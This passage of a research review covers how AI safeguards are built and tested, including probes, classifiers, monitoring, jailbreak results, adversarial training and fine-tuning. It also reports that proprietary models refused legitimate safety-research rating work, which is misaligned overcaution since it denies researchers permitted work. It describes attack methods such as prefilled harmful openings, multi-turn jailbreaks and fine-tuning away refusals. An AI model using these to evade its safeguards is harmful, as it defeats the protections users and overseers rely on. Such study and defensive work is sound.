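ψ is the list of activations from all the model's layers, w and b are values learned in training, and σ is the logistic function. Training averages the score over 16 consecutive tokens so a single odd word doesn't cause a refusal. The probe needs very little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model.

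Red-teamers tried to get each version to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
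|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

If the older system still added 23% to the computation needed to run the model, the new one would add less than 1%.

The improvement in refusals depends on the baseline. A refusal rate of 0.05%, or one exchange in 2,000, is 87% lower than the 0.38% from 2025 but only about a third lower than the rebuilt older system's rate, and both intermediate versions refused less. Some of these refusals were presumably correct, so the false-refusal rate should be lower than 0.05%. False refusals are unlikely to affect all users equally, since Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers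 did.

The evidence on robustness is weaker than the table suggests. Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older system and one in 198,000 on the newest. If the newest system were no better than the older one, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The time spent on attacks also supports Anthropic's case. Nobody got half-detailed answers to all eight questions from the newest system in an estimated 1,736 hours of trying, while four attacks on the older system did so after an average of 27 hours each. No participant in the bounty programme managed it on the version with two classifiers in sequence, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

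The tests also used different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the older system and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the newest, so better training of the model itself could explain part of the difference. Cunningham and colleagues consider this a minor factor in their comparison of the first two systems, because earlier Anthropic research had found that a guarded model's robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. If that is right, most of a Claude service's resistance to requests about weapons of mass destruction comes from outside the assistant's normal training. The same may not be true of requests about fraud or harassment, which these classifiers were not trained to detect.

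### When two layers fail together

Suppose a model complies with 10% of a set of attacks, and a filter tested on the same set misses 5%. If the two fail independently, the filter also misses 5% of the attacks the model complies with, so the service fails on 0.5% of the set (0.10 × 0.05).

In practice, some attacks are harder than others for both layers. Say that nine attacks in ten are crude and one is skilful. The model complies with 2% of the crude attacks and 82% of the skilful ones, while the filter misses 1% and 41%. The overall rates are still 10% and 5%, but the service now fails on

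0.9 × 0.02 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.82 × 0.41 ≈ 3.4%

This is nearly seven times the first estimate, even though the failures are independent within each group. In the worst case, the model complies with every attack that the filter misses, and the service fails on 5% of attacks.

Layers can also share weaknesses because of how a developer builds them. Anthropic fine-tunes its classifiers from Claude Haiku, a small model related to the ones they protect, so a disguised request that gets past a classifier might well get past the main model too. An attacker who knows about both layers will also look for requests that get past both.

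Cunningham and colleagues measured this problem for pairs of filters. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the small classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute. The probe also worked well by itself, with an attack success rate of about 1.4%. A developer can therefore gain more from adding a second filter that works differently than from adding another of the same kind.

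An attack that gets past every layer may still make the model's answers worse than usual. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks similar to those that had evaded the older classifiers. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other. Developers probably can't rely on this effect, because newer research cited in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) indicates that the loss disappears as models become more capable.

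### Watching accounts and checking identities

A filter usually checks one conversation at a time. An attacker can spread a project over many conversations, each of which looks harmless, or keep rewording a request until one version works. To catch this, a company has to connect activity over time.

日本時事新聞 reports that after a release, OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for users involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons or attempts to copy the model, and that it can combine evidence from several accounts. OpenAI may also disable an account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones, according to its statement *Our commitment to community safety*, reposted by The AI Brief.

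Even weak monitoring can make repeated attempts risky. If 0.5% of attacks on a service succeed, an attacker needs 200 attempts on average. A monitor that flags only 1% of attempts, independently of one another, has an 87% chance of flagging at least one in 200. The real chance may be much lower, because attempts by the same person resemble one another and an attacker may use many accounts. Someone who runs a private copy of a model can make all 200 attempts without being monitored.

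Most safety benchmarks measure the share of harmful prompts that succeed and ignore how many a person could send before losing access. Account monitoring could therefore make a hosted service safer in practice without improving its benchmark score.

Companies can also give different users different levels of access. OpenAI offers stronger capabilities to vetted security specialists through its Daybreak programme, and to vetted life scientists through its Rosalind model. ITPro reports that OpenAI planned to split up Daybreak as it tightened outside organisations' access to its models for security work. Vetting lets a company filter the general public's requests more strictly while still serving the experts whose harmless questions are most likely to look dangerous. Those experts have to prove who they are, and the company decides who qualifies.

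### Fixing a filter after a new jailbreak

A company that hosts its model can respond to a new jailbreak without retraining the assistant. If it uses constitutional classifiers, it can revise the rules, generate new examples, retrain the classifier, which is a much smaller model, and deploy it for every user. Changing the system prompt can be even faster. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt on the night it recognised the sycophancy problem.

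Such updates work best against exact copies of known attacks. Timm and colleagues expected providers to have patched widely shared jailbreaks, so they adapted public ones for their tests instead of copying them. Many of the adapted attacks worked on two of the four newest models tested, so blocking only the published wording does little to delay attackers.

A fix in one area may also not help in others. In the same tests, Grok 4.3 had ten jailbreaks that worked reliably on biological requests, and its successor, Grok 4.5, had none. But Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four areas: chemical, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Timm and colleagues recommend turning each discovered jailbreak into a template and testing many variations, because a patch for a single prompt leaves the underlying weakness in place.

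### Four hosted models under the same attacks

In July 2026, FAR.AI, the nonprofit where Timm and colleagues work, compared the newest models from four companies. All four models have closed weights, and the researchers accessed them through their developers' APIs with essentially the same set-up. They tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 designed by an experienced red-teamer. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in one of the five areas.

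| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimates the cost for Grok 4.5's weakest area, cyberattacks, at $24. These estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting an attacker's actual costs. The $14,000 estimate is a statistical lower bound, and there may be no universal jailbreak of this type to find. Even if 1,000 random attempts find none, the success rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000.

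The researchers didn't test attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which can work where fixed ones fail, so the two zeros don't mean that the models are secure. In a sample that people checked, the automated grading also missed 23.6% of the successful attacks and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes, so the true totals for Grok and Gemini could be higher.

These results suggest that being proprietary doesn't by itself make a model safe. Google keeps Gemini's weights private and has millions of users to learn from, but its model was far easier to jailbreak than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Timm and colleagues think Anthropic's and OpenAI's stronger results come from more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. This is plausible, since the tests covered the kinds of harm those defences target. But the researchers scored only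 the returned text, which doesn't show whether a filter or the model's own training stopped an attack. All four companies could have added such layers, so the large differences between them seem to reflect priorities and engineering more than access.

### Filters in comparisons with open-weight models

Benchmarks that include both proprietary and open models need a rule for handling filters. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced a Safety Index that combines five evaluations. Four are adapted from public tests: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, tests whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. The score combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless ones answered, and gives refusals more weight. The first version covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns,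 and leaves out areas such as bias, where the right answer is a matter of judgment.

Artificial Analysis tested proprietary models through their developers' own services and ran open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This setup suits its aim of simulating what a motivated attacker could do, since such a person would run an open-weight model without filters. However, it compares whole services with models running on their own.

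If a model refuses 80% of harmful requests when run locally, the same weights would score 95% on refusals behind an API whose filter blocks three quarters of the harmful requests the model would have answered. The 15-point difference would have nothing to do with RLHF, preference data or any other training of the model.

Benchmarks can reduce this problem by separating API refusals from the model's own, as Artificial Analysis does when it examines how models refused. Ubicloud, a cloud provider, excludes from its safety scores any prompt that a provider blocked before it reached the model, but this can also mislead. If a provider blocks 40 of 100 harmful prompts and the model refuses 45 of the other 60, the model scores 75%. Its real refusal rate would be 85% if it would also have refused all 40 blocked prompts, and 45% if it would have answered them all. Finding the real rate requires running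 the same weights with the filter switched off, which only the developer can do for a proprietary model.

### What open-weight deployers can add

A company that hosts an open-weight model for its customers can build most of the same layers. It can put classifiers on inputs and outputs, ban accounts, check identities and update its filters at any time. Openly available classifiers include Meta's Llama Guard and safety classifiers released by OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). Publishing a classifier lets researchers test, improve and adapt it more quickly, but it also lets attackers download it and test ways to evade it in private.

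The host can also use activation probes, since it has the weights. A company that rents a proprietary model over an API normally can't, because it receives only the text. Building a good probe takes suitable training data, however, and Anthropic trained its own on labels from a larger classifier it had already built. Timm and colleagues also recommend monitoring a model's reasoning, which may reveal a harmful plan even when the final answer is in code. A host can do this with any open-weight model that writes out its reasoning.

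These safeguards protect only people who use that host's service. The filter is a separate program, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it. Private users can also change how the model generates text or fine-tune away its refusals. A developer can publish a recommended filter alongside a model, but it cannot update a private user's copy or check whether the user has kept it.

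FAR.AI encountered the practical difference between proprietary and open-weight models in its own project. The team used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to draft the harmful requests for its tests. Proprietary models often refused to rate the drafts for technical plausibility and potential for misuse, even though the purpose was safety research, so the team used three open-weight models instead.

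## How far training protects against jailbreaks and later fine-tuning

Without filters, a model's only protection is what training has put into the weights. An attacker can either write a prompt that gets around this protection, which can work on both proprietary and open-weight models, or change the weights, which usually requires having a copy of them.

### Training on attacks

Developers can find attacks that work and train the model to resist them, as Meta did with its red-teamers' findings for Llama 2-Chat, but it is hard to get enough attacks. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) write that models quickly overfit to collections of known attacks, including real attacks on deployed products, and stay vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

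OpenAI therefore trained a model, GPT-Red, to produce new attacks, mainly prompt injections. In ordinary training tasks, such as searching the web, GPT-Red could alter one thing that the defending model would read, such as a search result. GPT-Red earned a reward when its attack succeeded, and the defender earned one for ignoring the attack and finishing the task. Both models learned at the same time, so each had to adapt as the other improved. In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often ended up using a narrow class of attacks, so OpenAI used many defenders. The training took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model.

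OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On one hard class of attack, GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attempts, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. In a separate exercise modelled on a public red-teaming competition, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded. GPT-5.6 was less robust on types of task and attack that OpenAI had kept out of its training, resisting between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.

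GPT-Red supplied the attacks for most of these tests as well as for the training, and GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many other ways. A smaller experiment by Wallace and colleagues is better evidence about the cause. They trained a small GPT-5 model against either learning or fixed attackers, and the model trained against learning attackers was more robust.

OpenAI has used earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2, and robustness has improved from model to model. This fits the idea that repeated training helps, but the repeated training here uses machine-written attacks. The method requires a lot of computation and a capable starting model, but it doesn't depend on user traffic or large amounts of human preference data. So far, GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks.

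### Longer conversations

Attacks over several turns are a serious weakness of open-weight models. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight such models. Single-prompt attacks succeeded 13.11% of the time on average, ranging from 6.35% to 21.97% depending on the model. Attacks spread over a conversation, typically of five to ten turns, succeeded 64.21% of the time on average, ranging from 25.86% to 92.78%.

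The researchers work for Cisco, which sells AI security products. They ran the tests with one of those products and recommend that companies buy this kind of protection, so they have a commercial interest in alarming results. They also slightly overstate the difference in their summary, describing multi-turn attacks as 2 to 10 times as successful as single-turn attacks, when the published rates give ratios of 1.7 to 8.5.

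Besides having more turns, the conversations used an attacking model that adapted to each reply, whereas the single prompts came from a fixed collection. *TRACE* (2026) cites earlier research in which varying a single-turn attack recovered much of the advantage of a multi-turn one. However, *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark that used the same harmful aims for single prompts and conversations, found that attacks succeeded more often as the number of turns increased.

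How well a model resists single-prompt attacks can be a poor guide to how well it resists attacks spread over a conversation. Single-prompt attacks succeeded slightly more often against Google's Gemma-3-1B-IT (15.33%) than against Alibaba's Qwen3-32B (12.70%), but multi-turn attacks succeeded much less often against Gemma (25.86%) than against Qwen (86.18%). Chang and colleagues suggest that Google's emphasis on alignment explains this. Gemma-3-1B-IT is also by far the smallest of the eight models, so it may just be worse at producing what an attacker wants. The study included no proprietary models, so it can't show whether they resist multi-turn attacks better.

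Training on multi-turn examples does help models resist jailbreaks. *X-Teaming* (2025) describes fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 14,000 conversations written for this purpose. The project's own multi-turn attack then succeeded 22.6% of the time, compared with 80.5% against a version without such training and 49.1% against one trained on an older multi-turn dataset. Averaged over two attack methods, the gap between the datasets was smaller, with success rates of 20.8% for the new one and 29.0% for the old one. The old dataset must therefore have protected better against the second attack, which succeeded about 9% of the time, compared with 19% with the new dataset. *X-Teaming* attributes this to the old dataset overfitting the model to that attack, the same problem that led OpenAI to build GPT-Red.

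### An order of priority among instructions

Many attacks work because a model treats an attacker's text as if it had authority. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) train a model to prioritize instructions in a fixed order: first those from the company that provides the model, then those from the application's developer, then those from the user, and last those in text from tools, such as web pages.

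The rule works down this order. If B is the set of answers still allowed and C the set that would satisfy the next instruction, then

B_new = B ∩ C if the two sets overlap, and B_new = B if they do not

If the company's instructions forbid revealing a PIN and a user asks for it, no allowed answer satisfies the request, so the model ignores it.

Guo and colleagues built training tasks that a short program can grade, such as keeping a password secret or never using a certain word. During training, a second model wrote instructions meant to make the trained model break these rules. The method needs no human preference judgments, and OpenAI has published the dataset, so open-weight developers can train models this way too.

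After this training, GPT-5-Mini's average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The researchers also paid people to attack both versions and refine their attempts. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks with the original model and 11.7% with the retrained one, even though they averaged 52 attempts per task on the retrained model and 33 on the original.

The training tasks involved passwords and banned words and included no requests for dangerous content, but the improvement carried over to such requests. With a safety policy in its system prompt, the retrained model behaved unsafely in 0.7% of cases, compared with 6.6% for the original. Safety training needs this kind of transfer to new situations.

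After the training, the model's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 in ordinary conversations fell from 71% to 66%, and its score on a measure of users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Leaving out the tasks that penalised needless refusals raised robustness slightly, to 95.7%, but cut helpfulness on safety-related conversations from 77.3% to 61.3%. The retrained model also remained vulnerable to persistent attackers. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against it, the attacker's success rate climbed steadily.

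### Reasoning before answering

A model that reasons before it answers has more chance to detect a disguised harmful request, which is part of the case for deliberative alignment. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Both scored 100% for safety when the harmful request was explicit, but were less reliable when they had to infer the harmful aim from scattered fragments.

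Training on harmless reasoning problems can also weaken safety. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that models trained this way may reason their way into complying with harmful requests. Adding as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety brought the attack success rate back down without hurting reasoning ability, although the model still sometimes produced arguments for complying.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) may explain why some models comply with requests they identify as harmful. The researchers trained a probe to detect signs of refusal in the activations of several reasoning models. These signs appeared earlier in the reasoning but dropped sharply just before the answer. The researchers traced the drop to a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another.

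### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Safety training can also be shallow, mainly changing how an answer begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2-Chat and Google's Gemma with the pretrained models they came from. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

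The researchers then gave each pair of models the same harmful answers and measured, at every position k, how differently the two would continue:

KL(π_aligned(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k))

Here x is the request and y_<k is the part of the harmful answer before position k. The divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-trained model predicted the next tokens much as the pretrained model did.

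Starting the answer with a refusal also made the pretrained models look fairly safe. The pretrained version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. Forcing its answers to begin with a refusal cut the rate to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the refusal's wording. Text that begins by refusing usually continues by refusing, and a model can learn this from pretraining alone.

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. Suppose safety training cuts the first probability to 0.001 but leaves the second at 0.9. In normal use, the model gives the harmful answer less than once in a thousand attempts. If the opening is forced, the model completes the harmful answer 90% of the time.

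Ordinary training rarely teaches a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. The example answers people write don't start with dangerous instructions and then turn into refusals. In RLHF, the model learns only from answers it produces itself. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no feedback on how to continue from one. More rounds of the same training wouldn't fix this, because the new judgments would also be based on the current model's answers.

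To fix this, Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples in which an answer begins harmfully, breaks off and turns into a refusal. They fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat on these along with ordinary harmless requests. The table shows how often three kinds of attack succeeded before and after:

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the answer with 5 to 40 harmful tokens | 42.1% to 57.0% | 2.8% to 4.5% |
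| Adding text found by automated search | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varying the settings for random word choice | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Llama 2-Chat had already gone through five versions of RLHF, using more than a million human comparisons. Further training on a few hundred artificial examples, of a kind no annotator would naturally write, removed most of a weakness that RLHF had left. The model's win rate on a test of general usefulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. For this weakness, the choice of examples mattered far more than their number.

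Later studies broadly confirm the finding. Fu and colleagues, for instance, also found that their safety training had the most to correct in the first ten tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that safety is shallow because models tend to continue consistently with what they have already written, and that this tendency may also cause weaknesses beyond the opening. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reviews evidence that safety also depends on a small part of the network. It cites a study which found that as few as 5% of neurons account for more than 90% of the effect.

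The remedies work better on some models than on others. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested a newer training method on five models, using attacks that supply a harmful opening for the model's response. The attacks' average success rate fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, but for Llama3-8B it was still between 83.5% and 87.5%. The method did not include training on such openings, and the paper suggests that some models may need it.

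Safety training that acts early in an answer is not necessarily bad. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess a request and record a decision before it responds. The training mostly affects these two steps, and its influence fades afterwards. Qi and colleagues' measurements come from two older models that answer immediately, so they may not apply directly to models that reason first.

### How fine-tuning removes refusals

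Publishing a model's weights lets anyone fine-tune it, and fine-tuning can remove refusals even when nobody intends it to. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2-Chat gave harmful answers to 1.5% of Qi and colleagues' test requests. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the rate was 23.4% for a version trained to summarise conversations, 15.4% for one trained to write database queries and 3.3% for one trained on school mathematics. The same three datasets barely affected Gemma, whose rate never exceeded 2.9%. Fine-tuning Llama 2-Chat on harmful examples raised its rate to 88.9%.

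Harmful fine-tuning changed the first few tokens most, so Qi and colleagues tried protecting them. Their method reduces each training update according to how much more probable a token has become than it was in the original model:

weight = 2 / (1 + ratio^β)

Here ratio is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and β sets the strength of the protection. The researchers used β = 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If a token has become four times as probable, its weight is 0.12 with β = 2 and 0.93 with β = 0.1. The model can therefore learn its new task while the opening of its answers stays close to the original.

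With this protection, the rate of harmful answers reached only 4.6% after training on harmful examples and 3.2% after training on conversation summaries. The quality of the summaries hardly changed. A company that sells fine-tuning of its proprietary models can apply such a method to every customer's training run. With open weights, the person doing the fine-tuning decides whether to use it, so the method can prevent accidental loss of the model's safety training but not deliberate removal.

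### Llama 3 with and without its safeguards

In a FAR.AI study, *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of deliberately removing safeguards from five Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. They use "safety gap" to mean the difference between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them, not the gap between proprietary and open models.

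Most of Meta's original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology. With the safeguards removed, compliance rose to as much as 95%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons hardly changed, ranging from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest both before and after. Meta's safety training had made the models refuse dangerous requests without removing their knowledge of the subject.

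The researchers multiply accuracy by compliance to estimate how much dangerous help a model can give. At 95% compliance, the estimate would be about 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest, while at 5% it would be no more than 0.04 for either. The difference between the estimates at the two compliance rates therefore grows with model size, even though the original models look about equally safe. The measure is rough, because a model that guessed at random would get a quarter of the four-option questions right, and answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than guiding someone through laboratory work. Both removal methods were fairly cheap, and one left the quality of ordinary answers almost unchanged.

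### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a similar test before publishing gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They also criticise other developers for testing only the version they release.

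The model had gone through OpenAI's latest safety training, but its refusals fell to nearly 0% while it kept its general abilities. So even a leading proprietary developer's methods did not produce refusals that lasted once someone else controlled the weights.

Overall, the modified model was less capable than OpenAI's proprietary o3 on the company's own tests, but it performed about as well as o3 on four outside biology tests. In biology, it was at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models, and on most of the tests another open model already matched or nearly matched the original gpt-oss. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model did not reach "High" capability in either field. At that level, a model could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm.

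OpenAI was judging its own release, but Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same additional training, so gpt-oss may add even less to what was already available than the results suggest. The conclusion applies only to the models available in August 2025. Similar refusal training on a more capable model would be just as easy to remove, and removing it would expose more dangerous knowledge.

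### Training that resists tampering

Researchers are trying to build models whose safeguards survive fine-tuning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work in its survey of 16 unsolved problems. Papers that introduce new defences often report that the defences withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other researchers attack them, even the best last only several hundred training steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

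Greater resistance to fine-tuning might not stop a determined attacker. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They conclude that no safeguard can withstand unlimited fine-tuning, so the realistic aim is to make removing safeguards expensive enough to discourage people.

Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining looks more promising, because a model can't reveal what it never learned. The review finds that this works best when developers filter out whole areas of science, and less well for narrow topics or general tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology data for gpt-oss and saw no clear effect on the model's abilities. Shang and colleagues found that SafeLM's refusals survived fine-tuning on mathematics, but that is a much weaker test than a deliberate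 attempt to remove them. A model with no knowledge of a subject may still be able to answer questions about it if someone supplies the right documents.

### Testing released and modified weights

Modified copies of a well-trained model can still be unsafe, so tests of released weights and tests of modified weights serve different purposes. A hospital that plans to use a model unchanged needs tests of the released version. Someone estimating how much the model could help a capable attacker needs tests of what it can do after its refusals are removed. If the hospital fine-tunes the model on its own records, neither result is enough, and it has to test its own copy.

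Published results mostly concern jailbreaks rather than later fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. People have already shared thousands of language models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

Multi-stage RLHF, human preference data and deployment feedback all concern how the developer trains a model. They could explain why a proprietary model refuses more often than an unmodified open-weight one, but not why someone can remove the refusals from a downloaded copy. Some researchers have removed safeguards from proprietary models through the developers' fine-tuning services, but a company can restrict or withdraw such a service. It can't do the same with published weights, and gpt-oss-120b alone has more than three million downloads a month.

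## Fairness, annotators and remaining bias

A model that refuses dangerous requests is not necessarily fair. Researchers use "fairness" for at least four different things:

- refusing hateful requests, such as one for an essay denying the Holocaust
- avoiding stereotypes in answers, such as assuming that a nurse is a woman
- treating people equally, so that equally qualified applicants get the same score whatever their race
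- representing different people's values instead of answering every contested question from one group's point of view

Preference training directly targets the first two, because an annotator who sees a slur or a stereotype can choose the other answer. Unequal treatment is harder to spot. A score of 6 out of 10 for a résumé looks reasonable until someone notices that the same résumé got a 7 under another name. Annotators normally compare two answers to one prompt, but finding this problem requires comparing answers to two prompts that differ only in the applicant. Preference training also affects which values a model expresses, whether or not the developer intends it, because the reward model is trained on the preferences of particular people.

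### Whose preferences count

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls. They compared the models' answers with those of 60 demographic groups, on a scale where 1 means the two distributions of answers match exactly.

OpenAI's davinci, which had only been pretrained, scored 0.801 for people earning under $30,000 and 0.777 for those earning over $100,000. For text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, the order reversed, with scores of 0.692 and 0.708. The political results were similar, with scores falling from 0.772 to 0.661 for very conservative people and from 0.768 to 0.711 for very liberal ones. The newer model was therefore further from all four groups, but its scores fell less for wealthy and liberal people.

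One reason is that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, while people within any group disagree. The groups it matched best resemble the annotators OpenAI described for InstructGPT, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. Santurkar and colleagues caution that the annotators for OpenAI's products may have been different. Human feedback doesn't always cause such a shift, since AI21's model trained with it stayed close to the company's pretrained models.

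Averaging could also make a model one-sided. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer answer A to a contested question and 30% prefer B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A's score is higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, the best model under the RLHF objective gives A

(0.7 / 0.3)^(1/β)

times as often as B. With β = 1, the answers keep their 70:30 split. With β = 0.1, A is about 4,800 times as common, and the minority's preferred answer practically disappears. Hiring more annotators who split the same way would only measure the 70% more precisely.

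Company guidelines narrow the range of views further. Meta's annotators followed Meta's rules when choosing the safer answer, so even a very diverse group's choices would partly have reflected Meta's judgment.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, deliberately gave participants no such guidelines. They asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 models, often about values or controversial topics, and rate the answers. The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the US than overall, and Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa.

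The researchers then simulated letting a few participants choose one model for everyone. Representative groups of 100 tended to choose better than groups of 10. When 100 white Americans chose, the average rating across the US sample was higher than when a representative 100 chose, but non-white participants were worse off. Even the most popular model was participants' first choice no more than 45% of the time when they saw it beside at most three others.

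### Bias in reward models

A reward model can also be less accurate for some people than for others. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) studied this for African American English, a dialect many Black Americans speak. The study took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and translated the prompts and answers into the dialect using rules that speakers had checked. It assumed that the better answer was still better after translation.

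All 17 reward models in the study were less accurate on the translated versions, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. Twelve of the drops were statistically significant. One reward model scored a refusal higher for "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but scored the answer that supplied a PIN higher for "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Training against such a reward model could make a chatbot less safe for people who write in the dialect.

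The evidence that reward models penalize the dialect itself is weaker. All 17 models scored mainstream English higher than the rule-based translations into African American English, but these translations can sound unnatural. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American English higher and two showed no clear difference. Most of these texts were tweets, which are very different from chatbot answers. Mire and colleagues suggest that the loss of accuracy comes partly from how little African American English the preference datasets contain.

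*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that seven open reward models agreed most with people from the American South with less formal education, unlike OpenAI's early chat models, which favoured other groups. The reward models ranked demographic groups in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67. Instructing them to adopt a particular group's perspective did not remove the bias.

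Both studies used openly available reward models, so they can't show whether larger private datasets have made proprietary ones any fairer.

### What broader preference data changes

Newer public datasets include many more people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset Meta collected in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

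| | Anthropic's public data | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Prompts judged by at least ten people | None | None | 2,582 |

Before collecting the dataset, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the five countries and gave the same everyday prompts to 21 proprietary and open models. People's preferences varied widely. Nearly all of the models' English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. The answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

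Recruiting more annotators doesn't help if all the candidate answers are alike. When a model generated four answers in the usual way, at least one of them reflected traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking it to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised that figure to 60%.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to train two Llama models towards particular values. The fine-tuned versions beat the originals about half the time, no better than chance, when trained on ordinary candidate responses, even ones from 21 different models. They won about 70% to 90% of the time when the candidates came from a single model but were deliberately varied.

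GPT-4o labelled the training data and judged the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn these values but doesn't show that users prefer the outcome. It also didn't test for stereotypes or unequal treatment. The experiment still counts against a simple version of the data hypothesis, because the variety of the answers mattered more than the number of models they came from. Meta has published Community Alignment, so open-weight developers can use it too.

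### Overt and covert prejudice

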